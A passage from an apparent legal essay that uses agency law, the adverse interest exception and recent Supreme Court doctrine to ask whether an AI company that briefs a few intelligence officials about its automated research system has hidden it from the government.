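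So the lawyer would say that the company told the officials responsible for protecting the country's networks and secrets, and that it had no business deciding which of their superiors or critics should also hear. Congress could still ask questions, and its committees could issue subpoenas. Officials can also check one another while keeping the information confidential. Deeks (2020), in the *Yale Law Journal*, argues that officials who have to give one another reasons in secret make better decisions and are more constrained.

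This is a good argument for confidentiality, but *Slaughter* is about who can dismiss officials, not who may learn what they know. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the majority was raising the president "above his once coequal branches", as quoted in NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump’s Power Over Independent Agencies*. Congress also has its own claim to national security information. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Louis Fisher of the Law Library of Congress studied precedents from George Washington's presidency and concluded that they did not support exclusive presidential control. Congress uses classified information to supervise agencies, approve their spending and write laws, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026).

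The facts of the April briefing are a bigger problem for the lawyer, because nobody told the president's staff. Hamilton wanted a single president partly so that the public would know whom to blame. If the six officials keep the system secret from the White House, voters will hold the president responsible for a decision he never had the chance to make. His power to dismiss the officials doesn't help him if he doesn't know what they are doing. Even a president who knows may struggle to control an agency. In a passage Allison quotes, Franklin Roosevelt complained that trying to change the Navy was like punching a feather bed until you were exhausted and finding it just as it was before.

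Congress's freedom to ask is also of little use if its members have no reason to suspect that the system exists. And a president who can act in secret may not bother to persuade anyone. *Secrecy Surrogates*, a *Virginia Law Review* article, cites the minority report on the Iran-Contra affair, in which the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran and helped fund rebels in Nicaragua. The report's signers, including the future vice president Dick Cheney, generally defended presidential power, but they also thought a president should win support for his policies through open debate.

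The lawyer would have a much stronger case if the executives had briefed the president and at least one committee had known enough to ask about the system.

### Does the state know what the six officials know?

The company will say that telling the six officials was the same as telling the government. A rule in the law of agency seems to support this. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, defines an agent as someone who agrees to act on behalf of another person, the principal, and under that person's control. The law generally treats what an agent learns within the scope of his authority as known to the principal. A federal appeals court called this rule "axiomatic" in a passage the Institute quotes.

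If a tenant tells the landlord's managing agent that the boiler is leaking gas, the landlord usually can't escape liability by proving that the agent forgot to mention it. This is fair to the tenant, who did what he was supposed to do, and it gives the landlord a reason to choose agents who pass messages on. But although the law treats the landlord as knowing about the leak, he won't send anyone to repair it if nobody has actually told him.

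In a contract dispute with the company, it might similarly be fair to treat the NSA as knowing about the system, but that would not help a senator decide how to vote. Six officials' knowledge may be enough to hold the state responsible, but the people who make democratic decisions have to know about the system themselves.

In law, whose knowledge counts as the state's already depends on the purpose. In *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must find out about evidence that helps the defendant, even if only the police know of it. Otherwise, the police could deprive defendants of a fair trial by keeping quiet. When the government sues a contractor for fraud under the False Claims Act, one of the time limits runs from when the official responsible for acting on the facts knew or should have known them, so telling an official without that responsibility doesn't start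 the clock. If a court took the same approach to the invented company, it would ask whether the six officials were responsible for acting on what they heard. They were responsible for the security of government networks, but not for deciding whether the country needed a law on automated AI research.

### When the agent works against the principal

Courts make an exception if the agent has turned against the principal. *Imputation, the Adverse Interest Exception, and the Curious Case of the Restatement* (Loewenstein, 2013) describes the exception as covering what an agent learns in a course of conduct "entirely adverse" to the principal. For example, a bookkeeper who steals from his employer knows about the theft, but it would be odd to say that the employer therefore knows about it too.

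The exception is narrow. The Ninth Circuit's *4.13 Adverse Interest Exception*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western states, limits it to agents who act solely for themselves or a third party. If one of the six officials keeps quiet because the company has promised him a job, he may have abandoned the state's interests completely. But an official who keeps quiet because he sincerely believes that Congress leaks is still working at least partly for the government, even if he is wrong, and so is one who wants the NSA to get ahead of the Treasury. The exception would not apply in most realistic versions of the April story.

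Even if it did, the model instruction lists three circumstances in which a jury could still hold the principal liable for what an agent did within his authority. They apply to the April briefing as follows.

- The outsider dealt with the agent in good faith and had no reason to know that he was acting against the principal. The company could argue this if it expected the officials to report the briefing, but not if it had asked them to keep quiet.
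- The principal approved the agent's conduct or knowingly benefited from it. If the NSA's leaders learned of the silence and carried on using the system, it would be hard for them to blame the six officials alone.
- The agent was the principal's only representative, or the only officer in charge. This does not fit the April case, because the company could have told many other people in government.

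These rules are for private disputes. Courts are less willing to hold the government to what its officials do, as the Merrill brothers found when they claimed on their crop insurance. But the rules suggest a sensible test of the company's conduct, which is whether it had reason to know the six officials would not pass the news on.

The *Restatement* also suggests a test for the officials. An agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit. The principal can consent to otherwise disloyal conduct, but ordinarily only after the agent discloses all material facts. A principal can also choose not to know them, as members of the atomic energy committee did with the number of bombs. Congress has never heard of this system, so the six officials can't claim that it made a similar choice.

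It's less clear who the officials' principal is. They work for the NSA's director and the president, but Congress created their duties and funds their work. The *Restatement* allows two people, as "coprincipals", to appoint the same agent, and the senator might say the president and Congress have done something similar. The majority in *Slaughter* would probably disagree, since it regarded executive officials as the president's assistants. Either way, the officials have not told the president, so they have kept the news from someone they answer to. The Swiss inquiry into Crypto AG likewise found that the authorities shared responsibility for what their intelligence service had done, even though ministers mostly had not known about it.

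### A fuller question

The question "Did the company hide it from the government?" leaves out too much for a yes-or-no answer to be useful. It is better to ask who is withholding what, from whom and on whose authority, and whether the excluded party has a right or a need to know it.

A party has a right to information if a law entitles it to be told, and needs the information if it can't do its job properly without it. In April, the intelligence committees need to know that the system exists, but they probably have no legal right to be told. What information is withheld also matters, since Pozen's remedies for deep secrecy include disclosing secret activities in general rather than specific terms, according to Unredacted.

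The table applies the question to four versions of the invented case.

| What happens | Who withholds what, and from whom? | On whose authority? | Does the excluded party have a right or a need to know? | Who is mainly responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company tells nobody | The company withholds the system's existence from the whole state | Its own, as the owner of a trade secret | Congress and the security agencies have a need; California may have a right to a summary of any catastrophic risk the company has assessed | The company |
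| The company briefs one friendly agency and expects it to keep quiet | The company and the officials withhold the system's existence from the White House, Congress and the public | The company's own and the officials' discretion | The White House and Congress have a need, but probably no right yet | Both |
| The company briefs the agency in good faith and the officials suppress the news | The officials withhold it from their superiors and Congress | The officials' own, which they may be exceeding | The White House and Congress have a need; the intelligence committees gain a right once the agency plans a significant intelligence activity | The officials |
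| A law requires silence | The company withholds whatever the law covers from anyone without permission to see it | That of Congress, and of the officials or judges who apply the law | It depends on the law; Congress needs to know how officials are using it | Those who made and applied the law |

"Hiding from the government" is a fairly good description of a company that tells nobody, although "hiding" still suggests that somebody was entitled to an answer. It is misleading for the other three. The reporter's description fits a company that briefs one friendly agency and expects it to keep quiet, and the lawyer's fits a company that obeys a legal order.

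Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can order an applicant to keep an invention secret for a year, and can renew the order, if a defence agency decides that publishing the invention would harm national security. If a developer applied for a patent on a new way to break encryption and received such an order, it would be unfair to accuse the company of hiding the method, since revealing it could be a crime. But Congress could still ask whether officials were issuing too many of these orders.

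A case can also move from one row to another. Suppose the company expects the NSA to inform Congress, then learns in June that the officials have told nobody. It acted in good faith in April, but if it says nothing for another year, it can no longer claim that it thought Congress knew.

### Should the remedy bind the company or the officials?

If the company tells nobody, a law that only requires officials to pass on what they hear will achieve nothing, so the company itself needs a duty to report. If officials suppress a briefing, requiring the company to notify the same agency would only give them a second notice to suppress. The law would have to make officials pass the briefing on, and let the company go directly to a committee without fear of losing its contracts.

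If the company has chosen an agency because it expects the agency to keep quiet, there is a good case for requiring both to inform Congress. Suppose, as an invented example, that each would comply 80% of the time. One duty alone would leave Congress uninformed 20% of the time, while both would reduce that to 4% if the two failures were independent. But if the company and the agency had agreed to keep the secret, they would probably break their duties together, and the second duty would add little. Employees who could safely report the agreement would then be more useful than another duty for either side.

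If the law requires silence, punishing the company would be unjust. Congress could instead change the law or require officials to report regularly on how they use it.

*Slaughter* makes it harder to rely on officials alone. Before the decision, Congress might have set up an AI regulator whose leaders the president could dismiss only for misconduct or neglect, and required them to keep Congress informed. The Court left open how its rule applies to some unusual bodies, such as the Federal Reserve. But a regulator that made and enforced rules would be much like the FTC, so the president could probably dismiss its leaders for telling Congress something he wanted kept quiet. He can't dismiss a private company's executives, although he can punish the company in other ways, as happened to Anthropic in February.
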